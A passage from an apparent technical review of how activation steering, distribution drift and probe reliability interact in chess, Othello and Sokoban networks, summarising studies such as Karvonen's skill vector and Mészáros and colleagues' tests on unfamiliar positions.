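Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, had earlier run similar attacks on simulated humanoid robots, again without steering them. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An adversary trained as the blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed rather than by blocking it.

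The study also measured how unusual the victim's activations became. The researchers fitted a probability model (a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions) to activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to compute the likelihood of activations from other games. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely, and those from games against an opponent moving at random were only slightly more likely. The same method could measure drift in steered games.

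But the random opponent and one that never moved each won less than 1% of games in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, and 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. So activations can be almost as unusual as those under attack while the agent still plays well. A large activation distance in a steered game would be a reason to check the quality of play, but it wouldn't show that play had got worse.

### Copying good players does not prepare an agent for every opponent

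The theory of imitation learning in the previous section had no opponent who could choose where to take the agent. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies the case with such an opponent and distinguishes the value gap from the regret gap. The value gap is how much worse the learners do than the demonstrators when everyone plays as expected. The regret gap is the difference between learners and demonstrators in how much a player could gain by deviating. The paper constructs a game in which the learners match the demonstrators' states and actions exactly, so the value gap is zero, but the regret gap grows at least in proportion to the length of the game. This happens because one player's deviation leads to a state that the demonstrators never visited, so the learners had nothing to copy there.

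More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that in some two-player games with opposed interests, the amount a player can gain by deviating stays constant even with unlimited data. In their later three-state example, the opponent can move to a state where good play would punish it. A sensible opponent never makes that move against the demonstrators, so the recordings never show the punishment. The opponent can therefore profit from the move against the imitator. The Go adversary's weak opening moves worked in much the same way.

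*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that an exact match is enough to restore guarantees if the demonstrations cover every state. Covering every state is impossible for chess, but *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) replaces this requirement with a weaker condition on features that states share.

In steering, the unsteered network takes the place of the demonstrator. If an edit changes no moves in positions from the unsteered agent's games against Stockfish, steered games against Stockfish will be identical to unsteered ones. A different opponent could still lead the agent to positions where the edit changes every move. An estimate of how often an edit changes moves therefore applies only to the opponent whose games supplied the positions.

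Querying the demonstrator in newly reached states, as DAgger does, also helps here, and Freihaut and colleagues prove that it removes the dependence on coverage. An experimenter can easily query the unsteered network in any position from a steered game. But if the position is also unlike those that network was trained on, its output may be unreliable, and a strong engine would probably be better to query.

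## How networks play in unfamiliar positions without steering

If a steered agent starts to blunder at move 35, the edit may be the cause, or the network may play badly in positions of that kind even without steering. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how well the unsteered network plays in equally unfamiliar positions. Several studies have tested unsteered networks on unfamiliar positions, but not on positions from steered games.

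### A chess network with gaps in its training

Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. To control what the network saw, they first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than normal, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only through pawn promotion and made up less than 0.5% of the data. The network receives the current position as a line of text and picks one of 1,968 moves, and it can pick an illegal one.

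The researchers then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed and on some stranger ones. The Chess960 variant shuffles the pieces behind the pawns within certain limits, and another set of starting positions ignores those limits. In the most extreme set, White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, and Black has only a king. The last two columns show how often the network's move was Stockfish's first choice and how often it was in Stockfish's top ten.

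| Positions | Legal moves | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
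| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves in 1,000. Each time, it tried to move a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to shield its king. The network probably followed the rules so well because most of them apply to one piece at a time. A queen on e5 moves the same way whether its owner has one queen or three, and the network had seen queens on e5 many times. Choosing a good move depends much more on how all the pieces work together.

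### Why agreement with Stockfish can mislead

Part of the fall in agreement from 56% to between 22% and 31% comes from the measure rather than from worse play. If a position has four equally good moves, and the network and Stockfish each pick one at random, they will agree only 25% of the time, although neither makes a mistake. A Lichess puzzle, by contrast, usually has one good move, which a strong player will find.

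Starting positions have many reasonable moves. At most 20 moves are legal, and Mészáros and colleagues count about 12 as serious candidates, because the network and Stockfish rarely begin by moving a pawn just one square. With so few candidates, the top-ten figures for these positions are less impressive. A random pick from 12 candidates that included all of Stockfish's top ten would land in the top ten 83% of the time, not far below the network's 88.8%.

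On 100 familiar positions, the version of Stockfish used for testing matched an older version's labels only 63% of the time, so the network's 56.3% is fairly close to what one could hope for. On the unfamiliar puzzles, the testing version found the first move of the solution 99.2% of the time.

In the positions with extra pieces, one side is often winning easily, so it may matter little whether it mates in three moves or six. The same is true of the positions with knights and rooks, where White can waste many moves without losing its advantage. But the network's choices there look close to random. White probably has around 50 legal moves in a typical knight and rook position, so picking one at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 2% of the time and fall within its top ten about 20% of the time.

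The puzzles give the cleanest comparison because both sets have clear right answers. Agreement fell by only 2.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. The share of puzzles the network solved completely fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. An extra queen apparently does little harm to the network's play when there is a sharp tactic to find.

The network's first moves in Chess960 suggest a weakness. It pushed the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72% of the starting positions, compared with 28% for Stockfish, which adapted its choice much more to the arrangement of the pieces. The network seems to have carried over habits from standard chess.

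Centipawn loss is a better measure of quality because it doesn't penalise choosing one good move over another. It is the difference between an engine's evaluations of the best move and the chosen move, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss and colleagues use it to score language models on familiar and unfamiliar positions, and count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated. For a study of drift, it would be better to report illegal moves separately, since a single average might not show which kind of failure had increased. It would also help to report the change in expected game result, because giving away a rook barely changes the expected result for a player who is three queens ahead.

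### Whole games from unusual starting positions

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play 100 full games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. They added Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Those games used Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants.

| Game | Legal moves | Score against engines | Lichess rating | Average rating of Lichess opponents |
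|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 1,550 | 1,572 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 1,571 | 2,041 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 1,178 | 1,650 |

In standard chess the network ranked between the second- and third-strongest of the five engines, but in Chess960 it ranked between the two weakest. Its rating fell by roughly 225 to 255 Elo points relative to each of the five engines. A full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, so the drop came from how the network played afterwards, with ordinary pieces in unusual places, and not from bad opening moves.

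This is probably the best available evidence of how much unfamiliar positions alone might weaken a steered agent's play, although a steered game begins normally and may never reach positions as unfamiliar as these. Horde is weaker evidence because it changes the aim of the game as well as the position. The network still won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black, compared with 31 as White, perhaps because capturing pieces helps in both Horde and standard chess.

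On Lichess, the network's Chess960 rating was about the same as its standard rating. The researchers suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so Chess960 weakens them too, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. If so, how much drift hurts a network's results depends partly on whether unfamiliar positions weaken its opponent as much.

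The evidence for this is weak, however. Lichess rates each variant separately, and the network faced people in only 14% of its standard games but 57% of its Chess960 games, and other programs in the rest. The Chess960 rating is also hard to reconcile with the results. The network scored 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2,041, which would normally imply a rating near 1,900, so the opponents probably varied widely in strength.

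### Legal moves as a warning sign

Illegal moves are easy to count, but they would have revealed little of the drift in the Chess960 games. At the rates in the table, a 40-move game would contain an average of 0.03 illegal moves in standard chess and 0.26 in Chess960. Most games would contain none, even though the network played much worse in Chess960. These games would also have met Karvonen's 98% threshold for legal moves under steering. Chess-GPT itself won much less often when games began with 20 random moves. Counting illegal moves can't detect drift in Leela at all, because the program only chooses among legal moves.

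An illegal move is still informative, and even a network that rarely makes one can break the rules in many of its games. If 0.64% of moves are illegal, as in the Chess960 games, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 moves is 1 − 0.9936^40 ≈ 23%.

The difference between counting failed games and counting illegal moves helps to reconcile the results above with those of Balogh and Jelasity, whose networks often broke the rules when games began in unfamiliar positions. On ordinary games, 99.85% of the moves chosen by their network trained on human games were legal. Against a random opponent, it failed in 11% of games after a normal opening, and in 24%, 36% and 50% after ten, twenty and thirty random moves by each side. If the network then made another 25 moves per game, failing in 50% of games would mean that fewer than 3% of its moves were illegal, similar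 to the rates Mészáros and colleagues found on most of their unfamiliar sets.

A network's tendency to play legal moves also varies with the stage of the game. Cao and colleagues found that in Othello-GPT trained on random games, the total probability of an illegal next move rose to about 7% by move 58. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) tested a version trained on real games by giving it random legal sequences. The model chose a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. A rise in illegal moves during a steered game may therefore not be caused by steering.

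### The same board by different routes

A position can be unfamiliar to a move-history network because of how the game reached it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random ones. They found pairs of move sequences that led to the same board and therefore had the same legal continuations. For each pair, the network generated 30 continuations from the first sequence, using only moves to which it gave a probability above 1%. It passed if every move in those continuations also had a probability above 1% after the second sequence.

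The network trained on random games passed for 98% of boards, while the championship network passed for almost none. The test is strict because a single move falling below 1% in any of the 30 continuations counts as a failure, even if the network's most probable move is the same after both sequences. The sequences also came from random games, which were unfamiliar to the championship network, so the result doesn't show how much the sequence of moves would matter on boards from championship play.

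In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues let each network generate whole games, but sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal one. With no replacements, both networks produced only legal games. With 1% of moves replaced at random, 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal, and with 10% replaced, only 5% did. For the network trained on random games, at least 97% of games stayed legal, even with half its moves replaced.

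The 66% figure understates the damage because it includes games in which no move was replaced. In a game of about 60 moves, a replacement rate of 1% leaves roughly 55% of games untouched. Of the rest, only about a quarter can have stayed legal, even though most would have had just one move replaced. An edit that occasionally changes a move disturbs the game record in much the same way, so even a weak edit could lead a network like this one to make illegal moves.

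But a game "fails" here if it contains even one illegal move. If 5% of moves were illegal, as in the test on random sequences, only about 5% of 60-move games would have no illegal moves. The two results are therefore consistent, even though the failure rate for whole games looks much worse.

The championship network's perfect record without replacements also shows that a network's own games can make it look more reliable than it is. Li and colleagues found that its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time on real championship games it had not seen. When it chooses every move itself, it can keep to familiar sequences. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that their chess networks trained on human games do the same. Steering or an opponent's moves could take a network out of those sequences.

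The championship network learned from far fewer games, which may explain part of the gap, since Balogh and Jelasity found that more training data reliably reduced illegal moves. Against a random opponent, their chess network trained on human games also made illegal moves less often than the one trained on random games, even when its own games began with 60 random moves. The gap is therefore not enough to show that training on random games makes a network robust.

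A long move record can also cause problems. Balogh and Jelasity limited their training games to 150 moves, counting both players' moves. Many of their networks became very unreliable past that limit, especially those trained to predict all the legal moves rather than the one move played. A steered agent that shuffles its pieces in a long ending could therefore fail even when the board position is ordinary.

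### How alike are the activations?

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, looked at the effect of the route inside a chess network. Their 12-layer move-history network learned from 94 million human games and recommends legal moves 99.9% of the time. They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended in the same position, and kept groups of at least ten. They then compared the activations at the end of each sequence using cosine similarity:

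cos(h₁, h₂) = (h₁·h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The test statistic is the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between activations in general. If the position had no effect on the activations, this difference should be close to zero.

Davis and colleagues ran a permutation test to find out how large a difference could arise by chance. They broke the link between activations and positions by assigning the activations to groups at random, then recalculated the difference. In 1,000 repetitions, the random groups never gave a difference at least as large as the real one at any layer. The real difference was 0.04 at the input to the first layer, 0.44 after layer 5 and 0.70 after layer 12, so the effect of the position grows stronger in later layers.

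This is good evidence that the network's activations are more alike when different routes lead to the same position. But the test only rules out the hypothesis that these activations are no more alike than others. That is much weaker than showing they are equal, so the test can't establish the paper's claim that the activations are "path independent".

A small difference in activations can change the move. In the two-activation network from the first section, the quiet move's score was the first activation and the attacking move always scored 2. Suppose one route to a position gives activations of (2.1, 1) and another gives (1.9, 1). Their cosine similarity is above 0.999, but the network plays the quiet move after the first route and the attacking move after the second.

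The comparison group also makes the test easier to pass. Two sequences that reach the same position are usually similar in length and share many moves, whereas with two sequences chosen at random, one may come from an opening and the other from an endgame. Some of the similarity could come from the shared moves or stage of the game. A harder test would compare each position with others at the same move number that differ by a single piece.

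Positions that occur at least ten times among 200,000 sequences are also likely to be common openings, and the network has had plenty of training on the different routes to them. At move 30 of a steered game, the activations might depend much more on the route, but the test has no data on such positions.

The chess and Othello results are compatible because Davis and colleagues compared activations in mostly familiar positions, while Vafa and colleagues checked whether the networks accepted the same continuations in random positions. Running the Othello test on the chess network would show whether similar activations also lead to similar moves.

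Networks that take the board as input largely avoid the problem, because two routes that lead to exactly the same input produce identical activations and move probabilities. That input can still contain a little history. The text that Mészáros and colleagues gave their network includes the move number and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and Leela's standard input includes a few earlier boards. But an odd detour drops out of Leela's input after a few moves, whereas it stays in Chess-GPT's for the rest of the game.

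The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, and it drew 41% of its fastest standard games on Lichess.

When the board looks ordinary again, a network that takes only the board as input is back to the kind of input it was trained on, but a network that takes the move history may still be receiving a record unlike any in its training. Measuring drift from the board alone could therefore miss some of it.

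## Whether probes still read the position correctly

Suppose a king-safety probe reads 20% at move 30 of a steered game. The king may be in danger, or the reading may be wrong. It could be wrong because the activations have shifted, the probe relied on a correlation that steering has broken, the network's own evaluation of the board is wrong, or the probe is partly reading the steering edit. These causes need different fixes, and more than one can apply in the same position.

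### Activations that shift

If an unfamiliar position changes the activations from h to h + δ, the probe's score becomes

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

In the two-activation network from the first section, w = (2, 1) and b = −3.5. The average position with a safe king scores 2.5, a readout of 92% safe, and the average position with an exposed king scores −2.5, or 8%. Suppose long steered games shift all activations by δ = (−1, −1), so that every score falls by 3. The readout for the safe king drops to 38% and the one for the exposed king to 0.4%. The probe now classifies both kings as exposed, but it still scores the safe one 5 points higher, and adding 3 to b would restore the original readouts.

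A shift of δ = (1, −2) is longer (2.2 instead of 1.4), but it leaves every score unchanged because w·δ = 0. So a large activation distance doesn't show that a particular probe has failed. Real shifts probably differ from one position to the next, in which case no single correction to b would work.

A readout can also mislead when activations look the same as before but the concept becomes more or less common. McGrath and colleagues fitted their yes-or-no probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose such a probe gives a readout of 70% for a threat that occurs in only 2% of ordinary positions. Correcting for the true frequency multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.98, which gives a probability of about 5%. If steering makes the threat ten times as common, the same readout corresponds to a probability of about 37%.

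### Correlations that hold only in ordinary games

A probe for king safety might mostly detect whether the king has castled. If 90% of castled kings are safe in ordinary games, the probe works well. But an edit that makes the network castle and then push the pawns in front of its king could reduce that share to 40%, and the probe would be wrong about most castled kings. Changing b can't fix this, because the probe now ranks positions in the wrong order. The activations may also look quite normal, since castling is common.

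McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such a dependence could arise. Suppose a group of activations marks the queen's square whenever the opponent can capture it. Their fitting method penalises non-zero weights, so the probe might keep them only for squares where queens are often vulnerable. It would then miss a threatened queen on an unusual square, even though the activations marked that square.

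Chess-GPT's square probes could have a similar weakness. In one of Karvonen's heat maps, the readout gives a very low probability that the black king is in White's half of the board. The king stays out of that half in most middlegames, so a probe could learn to give low probabilities there with little evidence about where the king is. A steered game in which the black king moved into White's half would be a much harder test.

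McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Testing a probe on new positions from the same kind of games as its training data doesn't rule this out. The held-out positions in their study show that the association carries over to other human games, but an edit could still break it.

### Networks that misjudge the board

Sometimes a probe accurately reads what the network represents, but that representation is wrong. If Chess-GPT loses track of a bishop after a long, unusual game, a good square probe will show the bishop where the network represents it. That readout is wrong about the board, but it may be exactly what an experimenter needs to explain the next move. A network that takes the board as input can't lose track of a bishop in this way, but it can misjudge the bishop's prospects. KataGo, for instance, estimated its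 chance of winning at over 99% shortly before it lost its cyclic groups, so a probe that read this estimate perfectly would have been badly misleading about the game.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the network is wrong. McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe on AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's evaluation of positions, then examined the cases where it was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for the capture, because the engine's search does that separately. AlphaZero's network has more need to account for it. The probe may therefore have read the network correctly and disagreed with Stockfish because the network and Stockfish's function were evaluating different things. An edit that often leaves pieces undefended would make such disagreements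 more common.

The puzzle game Sokoban provides examples of readouts in altered surroundings, though without an opponent. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read a network's plans from its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that this would never happen. The researchers then changed the levels by hand and inspected the readouts:

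| Change to the level | What the probes showed |
|---|---|
| No agent in the level | Routes from boxes to targets, which in some levels later disappeared |
| Five or six boxes and targets | Routes from boxes to targets |
| A new wall blocks the planned route | A new route in all five examples |
| A wall disappears and opens a shorter route | The shorter route in three of five examples |

These results are encouraging because a broken probe would be unlikely to produce connected routes. But they are a few handmade examples, and Bush and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them. The levels without an agent also have no later behaviour to compare with the plan. When the plan disappeared, the network may have dropped it or the probe may have stopped detecting it.

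The two missed shortcuts are similarly ambiguous. The old route still worked, so the network may have kept its old plan and the probe read it correctly, or the network may have found the shortcut and the probe missed it. Comparing the readouts with the agent's later pushes would distinguish these explanations. The same comparison could be made in chess with a probe for planned moves, although the opponent's reply can give the agent a good reason to change its plan.

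### Probes that read the edit

If an experimenter steers with the probe's own weights, h′ = h + αw, the score after the edit is

w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖²

The extra term doesn't depend on the board. In the first section's example, ‖w‖² was 5, so the edit with α = −1 would have lowered the score by 5 in any position. For a different steering vector v, the extra term is αw·v, which is zero only if v is at right angles to w. The edit is a shift with δ = αv.

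In one version of the piece-deleting edit, Karvonen chose the strength separately for each position so that the probe's score for the deleted piece would be −10. This makes the circularity explicit, because the probe would then classify the piece as absent in any position, whether or not the rest of the network behaved accordingly.

An edit can also affect other readouts. When Karvonen deleted a white pawn on c2 from Chess-GPT's internal board, the readouts for the other pawns became less distinct. One likely explanation is that the probes' directions overlap, so subtracting the c2 vector also lowers the scores for nearby pawns. There is related evidence from Othello. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that the 192 directions used to read Othello-GPT's board (three possible contents for each of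 64 squares) can be built from a smaller set of shared parts. About 60% of the closest matches to a square's learned vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether editing one square changes the readouts for others, but this shared structure makes it plausible.

If the edit acts at a single layer and the probe reads that layer, subtracting αw·v recovers the score without the edit. This correction fails at later layers, because they have processed the edited activations. It also fails if the experimenter edits several layers. Karvonen's most successful edit for raising the larger network's skill acted on layers 11 to 15, so by layer 15 the activations included the indirect effects of four earlier changes.

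Probe readouts can still be informative during an edit if they measure something the experimenter didn't directly change. Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent towards a long path by editing the squares on the short path and one step at the start of the long one. The probes then showed a plan that followed the long path. Each probe read only one square's activations, so the edits could not directly produce the readouts further along, and the network must have computed that part of the plan itself.

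The same caution applies to the impossible Othello boards that Li and colleagues wrote into Othello-GPT's activations. They started with an ordinary game and adjusted the activations until a probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's most likely next moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and wrongly included moves as errors. Across 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average error was 0.06 moves with the edit and 2.59 without it. Across 1,000 altered boards that legal games can reach, the averages were 0.12 and 2.68.

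The later layers applied the rules correctly even to kinds of boards that never appeared in the network's training. This is good evidence that the network can handle an unfamiliar board once its activations represent it. But it doesn't show whether probes read unfamiliar boards accurately, because the activations were edited to produce a chosen probe output.

Li and colleagues also examined the probe readouts layer by layer. In the case they illustrate, they changed the colour of a disc on c4 at the fifth layer, but the probe read the original colour again at the next layer. The original colour stopped returning only after they repeated the edit at later layers. The network was probably restoring the disc from the unedited move record. Probing only the edited layer would have suggested that the edit had succeeded.

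### Chess-GPT after random moves

Chess-GPT's square probes are 99.6% accurate on ordinary games, or wrong about one square in every four boards. Karvonen doesn't report their accuracy in games that began with random moves. Even a small drop there could reflect a serious error. If the probes misplaced the king in every position, getting two squares wrong each time, their accuracy would fall by only about three percentage points. It would therefore be useful to report accuracy separately for each type of piece, and for pieces on unusual squares.

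Karvonen tested the skill probe, which distinguishes players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050, on 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. In ordinary cases, it was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. "Low skill" correctly describes the moves played so far, since random moves are terrible. But it would be a mistake to treat the readout as the strength of the player who takes over after them, or as the limit of what Chess-GPT can do.

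Karvonen's explanation is that the network predicts moves weak players would make because the game so far has been badly played. If so, the probe correctly reads the network's estimate of skill, but this estimate no longer matches the ability of the player about to move. Adding the skill vector made Chess-GPT win far more of these games, which supports this interpretation.

The evidence isn't conclusive, however. Karvonen trained the probe on games by two groups of players, and random openings are unlike the games of either group, so a shift in the activations could also have pushed the scores towards "low skill". The success of the edit doesn't rule this out, because Karvonen's best skill vectors came from average activations rather than from the probe, and they might have improved play even if the probe had been misreading the network.

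A further test would be to let strong and weak engines continue from the same random openings. If the probe still gave higher scores to the strong engines' games but classified nearly all games as low-skill, its threshold would be too high. If the scores were the same at first and separated as good moves accumulated, the network would seem to be updating its estimate of skill from the moves played so far. Neither result would be conclusive, because the engines' moves might also differ from those of human players.

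The same ambiguity could arise in a steered game. Suppose an edit for aggression produces strange sacrifices and the skill readout falls. The edit may have changed the readout directly, or the network may be responding to the sacrifices in the game record. In the second case, the network might start to play worse for a reason that has little to do with aggression.

### An alarm for broken rules

It would help to have a warning sign in the activations that doesn't depend on any particular probe. Cao and colleagues tested a possible candidate on Othello-GPT. They measured the distance between the activations at consecutive moves:

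d(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖

They then expressed each distance relative to the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same move number in legal games:

g(t) = −(d(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Because of the minus sign, shorter steps than usual give higher scores. For each move, the detector subtracts the average g over the four previous moves from the average over that move and the next three, then multiplies the result by a constant. A high score therefore means the activations have started to change less than usual, which an alarm for sudden large jumps would miss.

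To test the detector, the researchers replaced one move in a random legal game with an illegal move, or with another legal one for comparison, and left the other moves unchanged. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. Suppose two illegal moves score 0.9 and 0.4, and two legal moves score 0.5 and 0.2. The illegal move scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

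The detector's AUROC was about 0.68, with a higher score on discs that trapped nothing (0.76) than on discs placed on occupied squares (0.60). It rose to about 0.75 when the researchers measured distances with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a limited number of features from a set of 8,192. A probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached a much higher AUROC of 0.94, but it needs examples of the violations it is meant to detect.

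At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, the step-length detector flagged about two thirds of illegal moves, but it also flagged 37% of legal ones. It can't warn an experimenter before the agent acts, because calculating a score requires the next three moves.

The larger difficulty is that a steered game can be full of strange positions without containing an illegal move, and this detector groups those positions with ordinary ones. When the researchers compared legal moves with each other, the AUROC was close to 0.5, as expected for a detector of illegal moves. They didn't test whether it responds to unfamiliar legal positions. This version of Othello-GPT would be a poor choice for that test because it was trained on random legal games, in which odd positions are common. An unfamiliar legal move might even produce a longer step than usual, which the detector would score as especially normal.

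A better experiment would use the Othello-GPT trained on championship games and compare its step lengths in championship games and random legal games. Even if the detector could distinguish the two, it would only flag unfamiliar positions, without showing whether a particular probe had misread them.

### Checking a readout

The most direct check is to compute the concept from the board and compare it with the probe's output. Replaying the moves gives the exact location of every piece, and an engine can supply many other concepts. McGrath and colleagues took king safety, mobility and threats from Stockfish 8, and wrote code for 116 more specific concepts, such as pins and forks. The engine's formula for king safety is an approximation, presumably designed for ordinary positions, so some of the disagreements in very strange positions are worth inspecting by hand. Player skill is harder to check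 because it can't be calculated from a single board.

Running the network again on the same position without the edit, as measuring activation distances also requires, gives a probe readout that the edit doesn't affect. The difference between the steered and unsteered readouts shows how much the edit changes the score in that position. The unsteered readout can still be wrong for any of the other reasons.

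The experimenter also needs to test the probe on positions from steered games, using labels computed from the board. Reporting both accuracy and AUROC helps to identify the problem. In the example with δ = (−1, −1), accuracy fell to 50% for equal numbers of safe and exposed kings, but the ranking was unchanged. If the ranking gets worse too, fitting a new probe on some of the steered positions can show whether the information is still there. The usual patterns would be:

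| Cause of the wrong readout | Second pass without the edit | Ranking on steered positions |
|---|---|---|
| The activations have shifted | Still wrong | Mostly right if the shift is uniform |
| A correlation has broken | Still wrong | Worse, but a new probe does better |
| The network misjudges the board | Still wrong | Worse, and a new probe may not help |
| The probe reads the edit | Right again | Mostly right if the edit is constant |

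A new probe's failure doesn't prove that the network represents the board incorrectly, because the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read. The network's moves can provide further evidence. If the probe places a bishop on a square where there isn't one, and Chess-GPT keeps outputting bishop moves from that square, the probe has probably read the network correctly.

These tests should use many games and compare steered with unsteered positions at the same move number, because probe accuracy can vary over a game even without drift. Li and colleagues found that some of their probes read an Othello square less accurately if its contents had just changed or had stayed the same for a long time. Forty positions from one game share most of their pieces and history, so an experimenter shouldn't count them as forty independent tests when calculating the margin of error. Cao and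 colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole games rather than individual moves, and the same method would suit a probe test on steered games.

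## Whether the edit still has its intended effect

Adding αv shifts the activations by the same amount at move 30 of a steered game as at move 1. Its effect on the chosen move can be quite different, because that effect depends on what the later layers do with the shifted activations.

### Why one vector acts differently in different positions

Let F(h) be the network's score for some kind of move, such as an attack, given the activations h at the edited layer. For a small edit,

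F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α ∇F(h)·v

The gradient ∇F(h) gives the rate at which the score rises with each activation. It changes with h because the later layers contain non-linear steps. If they only multiplied by fixed weights and added, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and one vector would change the score equally on every board. A common non-linear step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit that is positive in one position and far below zero in another therefore passes on the effect of a small edit only in the first. As a result, a vector that suits ordinary positions on average is only a local approximation to what would work elsewhere.

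An average effect can hide large differences between positions. Suppose that adding v raises the attack's score by 1 in 80% of ordinary positions and lowers it by 1 in the other 20%, for an average effect of +0.6. If drift changes the mix to 40% and 60%, the average becomes −0.2, and the edit now discourages attacks on average, even though neither the vector nor its effect on either kind of position has changed.

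Even a constant effect on the scores can change moves in some positions and not in others. In the two-activation example, the edit with α = −1 lowered the quiet move's score by 2, which was enough to overturn a lead of 1. If the quiet move had led by 5, its probability would have fallen only from 99.3% to 95.3%. An edit that stops changing moves late in a game may therefore still be affecting the scores, but in positions where one move is too far ahead to be overtaken. Comparing the scores with and without the edit would show whether it is.

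In language models, steering vectors work on average for many behaviours, but on some inputs they have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated what predicts these failures, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to compute the vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun argues that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

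Both predictors are easy to compute for a chess vector on ordinary positions and again on positions from move 30 of steered games. A fall in either would be a warning sign but not proof, because Braun compared different behaviours, not the same behaviour on increasingly unfamiliar inputs.

### A skill vector in full games

The main evidence from full games is Karvonen's 2024 experiment with the skill vector. The table shows Chess-GPT's win rates against Stockfish 16 at level 0, which plays at roughly 1,300 Elo. Each figure comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

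| Network and starting position | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector came from turns 25 to 35 of human games. Karvonen added it at every character of the game record, so it also had to work in openings and endgames, where the positions are quite different. Karvonen reports that it stayed effective at all stages, but the published figures are for whole games and don't show how much it helped at each stage.

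The gain from the normal start is small, and Karvonen reported the best of several settings for the edit. With 5,000 games behind each win rate, chance alone could shift the difference between two rates by nearly 2 percentage points, so part of the 16-layer network's 2.7-point gain may be luck. The 26.5-point gain after random moves is far too large to be explained by chance.

Win rates also compress differences near 0% and 100%, so it helps to convert them to Elo:

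Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For the 16-layer network, adding the vector raised Elo by about 23 from the normal start and 230 after random moves. Subtracting it lowered Elo by about 490 from the normal start and 200 after random moves. The best setting for adding the vector used layers 11 to 15, while the best for subtracting it used layers 1 to 15, so it is safer to compare each edit across the two starting positions than to compare the two edits with each other.

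### Restoring ability or correcting an estimate

The large gain after random moves could mean that the edit restores ability the network loses on unfamiliar boards. It could also mean that the network was imitating weak players and the vector corrects its estimate of their skill, as Karvonen suggests and the skill probe's low readings support. In that case, the network already had the ability to play better on these boards.

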